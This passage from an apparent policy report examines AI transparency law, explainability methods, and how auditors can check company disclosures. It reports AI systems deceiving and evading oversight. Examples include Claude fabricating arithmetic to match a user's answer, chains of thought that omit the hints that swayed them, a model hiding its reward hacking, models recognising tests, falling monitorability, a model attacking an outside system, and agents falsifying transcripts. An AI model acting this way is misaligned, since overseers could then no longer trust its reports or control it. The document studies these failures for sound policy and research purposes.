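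Attorneys general from both parties have asked Congress to act without reducing their own powers. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) describes a letter that 26 of them sent a week after the campaign groups' letter. They want federal experts to oversee safety testing and the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings. Publishing the findings would be a large change from California's confidential incident reports.

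The letter also asks Congress not to override state laws and to let state officials enforce any federal ones. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois signed it. They have a stake in the outcome, because a federal law that replaced SB 53, for example, would end the California attorney general's power to enforce it. Chen writes that the coalition also opposed shielding the leading companies from competition, but none of the five demands that Illinois published is about competition.

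Conservatives have a separate reason for wanting disclosure. *AI Transparency* (Burtell and Mahmood, 2026), a paper for the America First Policy Institute, objects that companies build political values into their models without telling anyone. Its main example is Google's Gemini image generator, which in February 2024 drew America's founders as black women. It also cites a study in which 23 of 24 language models leaned left on political tests.

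Burtell and Mahmood want Congress to make the largest developers publish a "system specification" describing the values and behaviour a developer aims for and how it adjusted the model after its initial training. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish similar documents, but Burtell and Mahmood find them too vague to check against what the models do. They also ask for safety plans, test results, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, who might receive a share of any penalty. Much of this resembles California's SB 53, but the paper adds political bias and children's safety, which SB 53 doesn't cover.

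Burtell and Mahmood do not want the government to choose a model's politics, but their proposal would require developers to publish test results on "ideological neutrality". A court might object to that requirement for the same reasons as in *X Corp. v. Bonta*.

### Whether industry support is self-interested

The economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) suggests that AI regulation is especially prone to this because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the companies do.

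Some of the developers' behaviour fits Stigler's theory. Anthropic had already published a safety framework when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little change from Anthropic but made its competitors publish frameworks too. OpenAI asked California to accept commitments the company had already made elsewhere. A national law could also free every developer from stricter rules that state legislatures might pass later.

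Some of the largest AI developers and their executives have opposed disclosure rules, which they would have little reason to do if such rules reliably protected them. OpenAI's president helped fund the network that opposed a co-author of the RAISE Act, xAI sued over AB 2013, and Meta refused to sign the EU's code. Each company appears to judge a rule by how it would affect its own business. Anthropic promotes itself as the careful developer, so it has more to gain from published safety comparisons than xAI does.

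A rule can be good even if its backers have selfish motives. Authors who want licence fees are also acting in their own interests, but they may still deserve to know who copied their books. Motives are more useful as a guide to the details of a bill, so when a developer endorses a bill, legislators should check what the developer asked them to remove.

Birhane and colleagues tried to document the industry's influence more systematically. They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, including lobbying, bribery and hyping a technology, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They picked 25 of the articles at random from a collection researchers had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two people labelled each article separately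 and then discussed their disagreements.

They found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (in 16% of the articles) and that it creates red tape (in 15%).

The total of 249 depends heavily on judgement. Before their discussions, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles also mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection but only 3% of the Reuters sample.

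The list is also broad. A company that ignores copyright law counts as an instance, even if it has no influence over any regulator. Lobbying means any communication intended to sway officials, so Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 would count as much as OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047.

A study like this can show which tactics and arguments journalists report, but not how often companies get their way. It misses cases where a company persuades an official in a meeting that no reporter hears about. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. They recommend, among other remedies, binding rules for contact between governments and the industry, which could make unreported meetings easier to study.

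Comparing successive drafts of a particular disclosure law with what companies requested would be more informative. Shen and colleagues did part of this for AB 2013. A change that follows a company's complaint doesn't prove capture, because the complaint may have been reasonable, but anyone can judge from the two versions what the public lost.

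## Can the output of a large model be explained?

A company can fulfill a duty to explain only if it can find out why its system produced a particular result. The EU's Court of Justice, for example, requires a company to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data. Engineers can usually explain how a program scored a loan application, if the lender chose a simple enough program. They can only partly explain a large language model's output, even when they built the model and can examine all of it.

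A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's result, generated afterwards by a separate method. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the result. Many post-hoc explanations are plausible but not faithful, and the person who receives one usually can't tell whether it is faithful.

### Dividing the blame for a refused loan

An applicant can learn from a counterfactual explanation what would have changed the decision, but not how much each fact about her counted. Attribution methods are meant to measure that influence by giving each input a share of the result. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members.

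An applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €12,000 scores 0.44 under the formula 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt, with both amounts in thousands of euros. To explain what lowered her score, the lender first has to choose someone to compare her with, such as the average applicant, who earns €50,000, owes €10,000 and scores 0.70. The lender then replaces the average applicant's inputs with hers, one at a time, and records how far the score moves. Cutting the income to €40,000 lowers the score by 0.20, and raising the debt to €12,000 lowers it by another 0.06, which accounts for the whole gap of 0.26.

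The order of the changes doesn't matter here because the formula adds two terms, but it does matter in most models that learn from data. Suppose the lender subtracts another 0.10 from the score of anyone who earns less than €45,000 and also owes more than €11,000. Her score drops to 0.34 and the gap grows to 0.36.

| Order of changes | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | −0.20 | −0.16 |
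| Debt first | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| Average of the two | −0.25 | −0.11 |

Whichever input changes second sets off the penalty and gets the blame for it. The Shapley value of an input is its average share over every possible order. In symbols, for n inputs,

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P + i) − v(P)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of inputs that changed before input i, and v is the score after those changes. Two inputs have two orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so software usually estimates the average from a sample.

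This is a reasonable way to split a shared effect, but it is a convention. The lender's program doesn't contain the number −0.25 anywhere.

The choice of comparison matters even more. Under the original formula, the lender might compare her with applicants who also earn €40,000 but owe only €6,000.

| Compared with | Their score | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | 0.70 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
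| Applicants with her income and less debt | 0.62 | 0 | −0.18 |

The arithmetic is correct in both rows. Using the first comparison, the lender would tell her that she earns too little; using the second, that she owes too much and that her income played no part. American lenders already have some choice of comparison. The official commentary on Regulation B lets them compare a refused applicant with all applicants or with those who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Two lenders could therefore use the same formula, follow the same rule and give the same person different reasons. A law that relies on attribution should at least make the lender state which comparison it used.

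Other attribution methods follow different conventions and often rank the same inputs differently. LIME makes many small changes to one application, has the model score each version, and fits a simple formula to the results. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, cites research showing that a company can abuse both LIME and SHAP, a popular tool for estimating Shapley values, to make an untrustworthy model look reliable. Both tools feed the model altered applications, many of which look unlike any real one. A dishonest lender could build a program that recognises the altered applications and scores them by a harmless rule, but scores real applicants partly by race. The tool would then report the harmless rule. To catch this, a regulator would have to look at the lender's decisions about real applicants.

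### Cynthia Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders, courts and hospitals should avoid the problem by using models that people can read. She argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation can't agree with the original model in every case. If it did, it would itself be a complete model, and nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong about some people, and they have no way of knowing. A readable model needs no separate explanation, so it avoids this error.

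Rudin's example is a one-sentence replacement for COMPAS, the program used in American bail decisions. Her rule predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky report that it does about as well as COMPAS. A defence lawyer can see at once that the rule counts a client's youth and sex against him, and can object.

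Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky point out that a short formula is readable only if its inputs also mean something. If a lender's data team first reduces 200 facts about an applicant to two invented quantities, the applicant learns nothing from a formula that adds them.

Since simpler models often perform almost as well, a law could require companies to justify using unreadable ones. A lender, for example, could have to show how many more good borrowers its model finds than a readable one would. But Rudin's remedy of using readable models doesn't extend to chatbots. If a bank asks a language model to read an applicant's file and recommend a decision, it needs another way to explain the recommendation.

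### Looking for concepts inside a language model

Attribution methods also work on a chatbot's prompt. They can show that one word strongly affected the answer, but not how the model used it. To find that out, interpretability researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. Each layer turns each word fragment into a list of thousands of these numbers and passes the list on. Unlike the weights, which stay the same after training, the activations change with every text.

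A single number on the list rarely means anything by itself. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) explains that one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern spread over many neurons, and the patterns overlap.

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that researchers train to pull the patterns apart. It works in four steps:

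1. The autoencoder takes a list of activations, x, and computes a much longer list of "features". Feature k is fₖ = max(0, wₖ·x + bₖ), so it is zero unless x contains enough of a certain pattern.
2. It rebuilds the activations by adding up one fixed pattern per feature: x̂ = Σₖ fₖdₖ.
3. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λΣₖfₖ as small as possible. The first term penalises bad rebuilding and the second penalises the use of many features at once.
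4. Researchers read the texts in which a feature is largest and give it a label, such as "Texas".

If this worked perfectly, it would turn thousands of meaningless numbers into a short list of named concepts. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked whether it worked well enough to be useful. They tried to detect when a user was asking a chatbot for something harmful, even if the user had disguised the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the chatbot's safeguards. They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others.

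The best detector was a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations that the team fitted to labelled examples without using an autoencoder. It was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks. A detector based on one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even its own training examples. One based on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

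Smith and colleagues did find one use for the features, which was spotting accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simpler methods.

An autoencoder is hard to grade because nobody knows the true list of concepts in a real model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore built artificial data from features they chose. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. This means an autoencoder can rebuild activations fairly well from features that are mostly wrong. The result may not carry over exactly to real models, but it fits DeepMind's findings.

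Linear probes are more useful for monitoring a model than for explaining its decisions. A company can use a probe to flag dangerous requests with little computation, but somebody must first decide what the probe should look for and collect examples of it. An applicant who asks why a model turned her down may have been rejected on grounds that nobody thought to look for.

### Tracing a single answer

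A list of active features doesn't show how the model got from one to the next. Circuit tracing is an attempt to show this for one prompt at a time. Lindsey and colleagues used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. In one test, they had the model complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered Austin. The researchers wanted to know whether the model had worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had just memorised a link between the two cities.

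The researchers first trained a "replacement model", in which 30 million features stand in for many of the original model's neurons. They kept the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves from one word to another, and added error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. Then they calculated each active feature's influence on each later one by multiplying the first feature's activation by the strength of the connection between them. They removed the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand and drew the result as a diagram.

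In the diagram, one path led from Dallas to Texas, and then from Texas and "capital" together to Austin. Another led directly from Dallas to Austin. The model had apparently combined real two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

Because the diagram describes the replacement model, the researchers had to check it against Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, Claude answered Sacramento.

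Another of their examples is closer to the decisions that worry regulators. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. It asked what other symptom a doctor should ask about. Claude suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentioned pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude suggested asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem instead. A doctor could use an explanation like that, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that their tools are not advanced enough for anyone to trust a model's medical answers without a human expert.

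The method gave researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even their diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model did. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it can't show why the model attended to one part of a prompt and ignored another. A loan file is also much longer than the example question about Dallas, and a bank that could partly explain one refusal in four would not satisfy the Court of Justice.

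*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes a later system that reduces the manual work by using a language model to group the features. On two-step questions about capitals, the system found the middle step for 97 of 100 prompts. It makes tracing faster but can't recover anything the trace leaves out.

### Turning activations into words

The most striking results of 2026 come from methods that translate activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that uses two copies of the model being studied. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the rebuilt activation match the original. A description that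 allows a close match must carry much of the same information, and the descriptions preserved 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. That led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. A regulator could accept this as an explanation, because it identifies a cause that others can confirm in the training data and the company can fix.

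The method can also help uncover a model's hidden purpose. Researchers had trained a model to exploit known biases in the program that graded its answers, and not to disclose this. AI agents investigating the model found the cause of its behaviour more effectively when they had the descriptions, and could succeed without seeing the training data. An auditor could try a similar search on a chatbot suspected of favouring its owner's products.

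But the training rewards accurate rebuilding, and a false description can still help with that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often get the theme right and the details wrong. For example, if a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. They therefore treat descriptions as leads to check by other means. If a bank copied a description into a refusal letter, the applicant might try to correct a debt that was never on record.

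*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens that requires less computation. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations would affect the words the model later produced, and averaged the effect over a thousand texts. The lens can list the words that any activation makes more likely, now or later, even if the model never uses them. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it showed that the model had detected a bug in some code and had identified planted instructions in search results.

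The lens finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that reveals intermediate steps more reliably. Either version shows which ideas are present but little about how the model combined them. If the lens listed "debt" and "divorce" while a model read a loan file, the bank would know that both ideas had come up but not whether the divorce had counted against the applicant.

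Two of the leading research teams no longer make a complete account of a model their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason he gives is that the company now urgently needs interpretability tools to catch and investigate misbehaviour in current models. So these changes don't prove that a full explanation is impossible, but legislators shouldn't write a law that depends on having one soon.

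Even a model's developer cannot always explain its output. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real outside system during a security test, Anthropic searched its training process for the source of the model's biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, even though it had the weights, the training data and leading interpretability researchers. It did find that the problem had become less common in later models, and it had a hypothesis about why.

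### Asking the model to explain itself

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text researchers call a chain of thought. This text may not describe what the model did, so a company that gives it to the person affected may not have explained the output.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. When asked how it had done this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. The trace showed instead that one set of features estimated the sum as near 92, while another determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. Claude had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and nothing in the training forced those explanations to match the way it had learned to add.

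In a more worrying case, a user asked Claude for help with a hard calculation and mentioned getting the answer 4. One step required the cosine of a large number, which Claude couldn't compute, and the next step was to multiply by 5. The trace showed that Claude worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The written working looked like honest arithmetic to a reader, but when the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the working changed to match it.

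Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models leave out an influence of this sort in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

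Claude's reasoning omitted the hint in about 75 of every 100 answers that a hint had changed. The experiment is artificial and both models are now old, but the design resembles a discrimination case. If the hint were an applicant's foreign-sounding name instead of the professor's opinion, the reasoning might list her income and debts but omit the name that changed the decision.

Later work mostly measures "monitorability", or how well someone reading a model's reasoning can detect a particular kind of behaviour. This is a lower standard than faithfulness, because the reasoning can leave out a great deal and still reveal a bad intention. OpenAI has built 13 evaluations for it, covering 24 test environments. Some of the newest models are less monitorable than earlier ones. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card for GPT-6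 Astra, which reported a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than the previous model. It also thinks the risk may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about a long, complicated cyberattack, because the model would probably have to write down its intermediate steps. It is much less reassuring for explanation duties, because deciding on an ordinary loan application doesn't take much reasoning. A model could settle on a refusal as soon as it had read the file and then write respectable grounds for it. If the bank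 passed those grounds on, it might unknowingly break the rule about the principles "actually applied".

Future designs may reveal even less. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses a "looped" design, which lets a model do more of its computation internally before it writes anything. Several safety experts told the magazine they were alarmed mainly by the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping written reasoning readable. None of the explanation requirements discussed so far would stop a company from adopting a design that makes reasoning harder to read.

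*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) also proposes a method that compares a model's written reasoning with a trace of its internal computation and flags the places where they differ. This would give an auditor an independent check on the written reasoning, but the check could be no more reliable than the trace.

### What a regulator or an applicant could use today

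The current methods answer some legal questions much better than others.

| Question | For a scoring program | For a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| What change would have reversed the decision? | Alter the application and run it again | The same, with repeated runs because answers can vary |
| Does the system treat women worse than similar men? | Compare its decisions over many cases | The same |
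| How much did each factor count? | Shapley values, if the company states its comparison | A share for each part of the prompt, but not how the model used it |
| What procedure did the system actually apply? | Read the model, if it is simple enough | Partial traces and leads, for experts with access to the model's internals |
| Were the grounds fair? | Human judgement | Human judgement |

An investigator can answer the first two questions without looking inside the model. They need permission to run the version of the system that made the decision, along with the applicant's file and any instructions the company gave the model. This is black-box access, and an ordinary data analyst could do the work. A regulator with a limited budget should probably begin there, even for chatbots. The answers would cover many complaints about refused credit or biased hiring, and the applicant wouldn't have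 to trust anyone's account of how the model works inside.

Large models fall furthest short of what European law demands on the fourth question. One response is to ask why the law should expect more from a machine than from a loan officer, who can't describe what happened in her brain either. Müller notes that people are not especially good at explaining their own decisions, and that how much justification we demand from them depends on the stakes. He thinks the aim should be that people who use an AI system can justify the decisions they base on it.

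Regulators could realistically ask a bank to publish the grounds on which it refuses loans, and to show through repeated tests that its model's decisions follow those grounds and don't change with an applicant's sex or name. The bank would then be accountable for the grounds and the tests, as it is for a loan officer's training. An applicant would still lack a complete explanation of her own case. If legislators consider that unacceptable for loans or welfare benefits, then to be consistent they should follow Rudin and keep large language models out of those decisions.

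Methods that look inside a model need far more access and computing. An investigator must have white-box access, and Anthropic's descriptions require training two more copies of the model, so the computing bill grows with the model's size. Outsiders can practise on models whose weights are public. In November, Neuronpedia (2026), a website that offers interpretability tools to anyone, added data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models. A university could use such tools to examine a lender's system if the lender had built it on an open model. Someone turned down by a closed model can't use them, and a regulator would need the developer's cooperation or an order granting access.

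Even specialists have had little confidence in the older tools. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed 52 people who build AI systems and have experience with transparency, and interviewed seven more. Only 19 of the 59 answered a question about whether they trusted the tools' explanations. Twelve distrusted them, seven were sceptical or unsure, and nobody fully trusted them. Some had seen the tools give misleading or wrong explanations.

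The sample is very small, and the survey dates from March 2023, before the best methods for explaining language models existed. Its findings about how people use explanations are more lasting. Most of the builders used explanations to find faults in their own models rather than to inform the people those models affect. Some also said that experts in fields such as medicine often won't admit when they can't understand an explanation, so the builders never learn that it needs improving. Using the tools well took training in both the tool and the field, so a regulator would have to hire people with both kinds of training or train its own staff.

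## Can outsiders check what a company discloses?

Suppose a system card says that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 2% of test cases. To check this, an outsider has to find out whether the company ran the test and reported all the results, whether the tested model is the one the public uses, and whether the test questions resemble what patients ask. Each of these checks requires a different kind of access.

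### What each level of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes grey-box access, a level between black-box and white-box access that reveals some of a model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gave each possible next word. The paper also uses the term "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

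| Access | What an auditor could learn about the medical claim |
|---|---|
| Black-box | How often the chatbot gives dangerous advice on questions the auditor thinks of |
| Grey-box | The same, more precisely, because the probabilities show how close the model came to a different answer |
| White-box | Whether a systematic search or a little retraining brings out dangerous advice that ordinary questions miss |
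| Outside-the-box | Whether the company ran the test as described, and whether it left out a worse result |

White-box access is most useful for finding faults that nobody thinks to ask about. A program can use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a bad answer. Retraining the model on a few examples can show whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. But to check a disclosure, an auditor often needs the company's records more than its model. With every weight, she could measure the error rate herself and still not know that the company ran its test five times and published the best result.

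*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it works on any kind of model, exposes fewer secrets and provides direct evidence of how the system behaves. That is a good argument for audits that measure how often a chatbot errs. Google went further while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

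A law that granted "grey-box access" would have to define the term. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to logs, system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and records of the tools a model used, but not to the model's internals. It also notes that a regulator called in after an accident typically starts with black-box access and needs the company's cooperation to get anything more.

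### How many trials it takes to find a rare fault

Suppose the chatbot recommends a lethal dose once in every 10,000 medical questions. If a fault has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor needs

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Suppose a chatbot recommends a lethal dose in answer to one in every 10,000 medical questions. An auditor would have to ask about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, and one who asked only 1,000 would have less than a 10% chance. Yet if the public asked a million medical questions a day, the chatbot would recommend a lethal dose about 100 times a day.

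Somebody also has to judge the answers. At one minute each, 30,000 answers would take 500 hours. Software can do much of the grading, but it may miss the one answer that matters. If each trial takes an AI agent several hours, 30,000 trials may cost too much to run.

The questions must also resemble a random sample of what users ask. An auditor who asked thirty thousand rewordings of the same hundred questions would learn mostly about those hundred. Random testing might never reveal a fault that appears only after a user enters a secret phrase. Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of questions can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

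### Whether the public uses the model that the auditor tested

An accurate audit can go out of date quickly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. The project made 248,400 requests over 13 months. A year later, providers had retired two of the four models tested in September 2025 and withdrawn a third from the service used for testing. The fourth kept its name, but the advantage it gave founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

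The replacement models also favoured elite universities, so the old audit remained a useful warning, but its numbers no longer described any model on offer. Yet New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software for up to a year. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and they missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check.

A company can also change a chatbot's behaviour without changing the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that it can alter system prompts, safety filters, search tools and the rules that send each question to one of several models. They warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

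Some providers might deliberately substitute a smaller model because it costs less to run. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such swaps from text alone in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Programs trained to tell a model's answers from those of a compressed version were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name didn't help much either, since a provider can instruct it to give a false one. A provider could also recognise an auditor's standard questions and send only those to the genuine model. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests.

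Newer tests do better but would be risky grounds for an accusation. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method for detecting a provider that uses a substitute model for 10% of requests. The method caught the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. At that rate, a regulator who checked 100 honest services could wrongly accuse about seven. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing checks either flag honest providers after permitted changes or miss variants of the promised model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that other methods need access to the model's internals or honest reporting by the provider. Cai and colleagues' comparisons also depend on the auditor having genuine answers to compare with, which are hard to get when only the suspected company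 runs the model.

A provider could also leave the model unchanged but alter its answers before the auditor sees them. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyses this possibility. Suppose an auditor sends a lender 100 applications from men and 100 from women, and the lender's model accepts 60 men and 40 women. If the audit allows acceptance rates to differ by five percentage points, the lender can pass by reporting 15 of the rejected women as accepted.

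The auditor can respond by planting "canaries", cases that would reveal a changed answer. If six of the 60 refused women were canaries and the lender picked 15 refusals to change at random, it would change at least one canary about 84% of the time. But this doesn't work if the lender can recognise the canaries.

### Familiar questions and hidden training data

A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions and answers. A 2% error rate on its system card might then apply only to questions the model had already seen. Auditors can write new questions, but sending them to the company's servers may give the company a copy. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to work in secure environments where the company can't watch.

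*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that recent models can recognise tests and change their behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's statement that the 2026 model of that name could often tell tests from real use without mentioning this in its output.

Checking what a company says about its training data is harder still. A membership test tries to work out from outside whether a particular text was in the data. The usual method measures how well the model predicts each word:

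surprise = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of the text's n words. Low surprise suggests that the model has seen the text before. But a model also predicts clichés and famous quotations easily, so a conventional romance it never saw may score lower than an experimental novel it did. The tester might compare a novelist's book with similar books published after training ended, but the model may simply find recent slang and events harder to predict.

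The probabilities may not be available either. According to Cai and colleagues, OpenAI's developer service gave them for up to 20 candidate words at each step in March 2025, and Anthropic's gave none. A chatbot's reciting several pages of a novel is much stronger evidence, though it may have learned them from copies on other websites. If it can't recite them, the novelist learns almost nothing, because models train on far more text than they can repeat.

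### Secure access to the company's systems

The most practical remedy is to let auditors work on site at the company, or run tests through a connection that prevents them from copying the weights. Casper and colleagues compare on-site access to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. An on-site auditor can compare the system card with the original test records and ask staff about any differences.

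Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance and give very rough cost estimates. A basic audit of one system, lasting weeks or a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer examination of the company's wider practices might cost $1 million or more, and continuous checking might cost several million a year. A large developer could easily afford any of these. Model size is not much of an obstacle, because the tests run on the company's own computers.

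Auditors can use existing methods for the two lower levels, where they may find carelessness and cherry-picked results but largely assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues think the two higher levels, which are designed to catch concealment, aren't feasible yet. On-site access is therefore better for catching honest mistakes than deception.

Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that somebody stole one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 worth of credits on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems while a mistake had left some sensitive model outputs exposed. METR believes nobody took them. Both incidents support keeping the most sensitive material on the developer's premises.

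### Cryptographic proofs and sealed chips

Cryptography could solve the problem of swapped models in three steps:

1. The company publishes a fingerprint of its model, a short number calculated from all the weights. Changing any weight would change the fingerprint.
2. The auditor tests the model that has this fingerprint.
3. With each later answer, the company supplies a proof that the model with this fingerprint produced it from the user's prompt.

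A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model's weights. Outsiders could then detect even a single substituted answer, provided that the proof also covered the system prompt and any filters. But the proof would not show that the model was safe, or that the company had reported its tests honestly.

Producing the proofs takes too much computation for today's large models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that such tools probably need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

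A chip can also run the model in a sealed area and sign a statement of which software and weights it used. This takes less computation than a mathematical proof, but users have to trust the chip's maker. Nvidia makes most AI chips, so a check on the largest developers would depend on a company with an even stronger market position. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this method on Nvidia chips for confidential evaluations, but only with small systems that the public doesn't use.

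Facchini proposes a simpler measure, labeling every answer with the exact version of the model that produced it. Customers could then tell when an old audit no longer applied, though a dishonest company could falsify the labels.

### Logs, whistleblowers and fines

Logs can show what a system did on a particular day, including the instructions it had and the tools it used. A company can make deletions visible by including in each entry a fingerprint of the one before, so that removing an entry breaks the chain. This works for systems of any size, but storing the logs costs money and keeping users' conversations threatens their privacy. The fingerprints also can't correct an entry that was false when it was written. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that AI agents had falsified small parts of about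 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from an OpenAI incident.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no technical method would detect from outside, such as the four test results a company chose not to publish. Protecting them costs the government little, whatever the size of the model. But an employee's word is weak evidence without documents, and if only a handful of companies build such models, she risks having few other employers to turn to. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to people who reveal hidden computing power, which would partly compensate them for that risk.

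Fines for false statements give companies a reason to tell the truth only if somebody is likely to catch a lie. They don't show whether a particular statement is true. Under California's maximum fine of $1 million, a company with a one-in-ten chance of being caught would expect to pay $100,000 for one false statement, less than the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimates. More audits would make the same fine a stronger deterrent by raising the chance of being caught.

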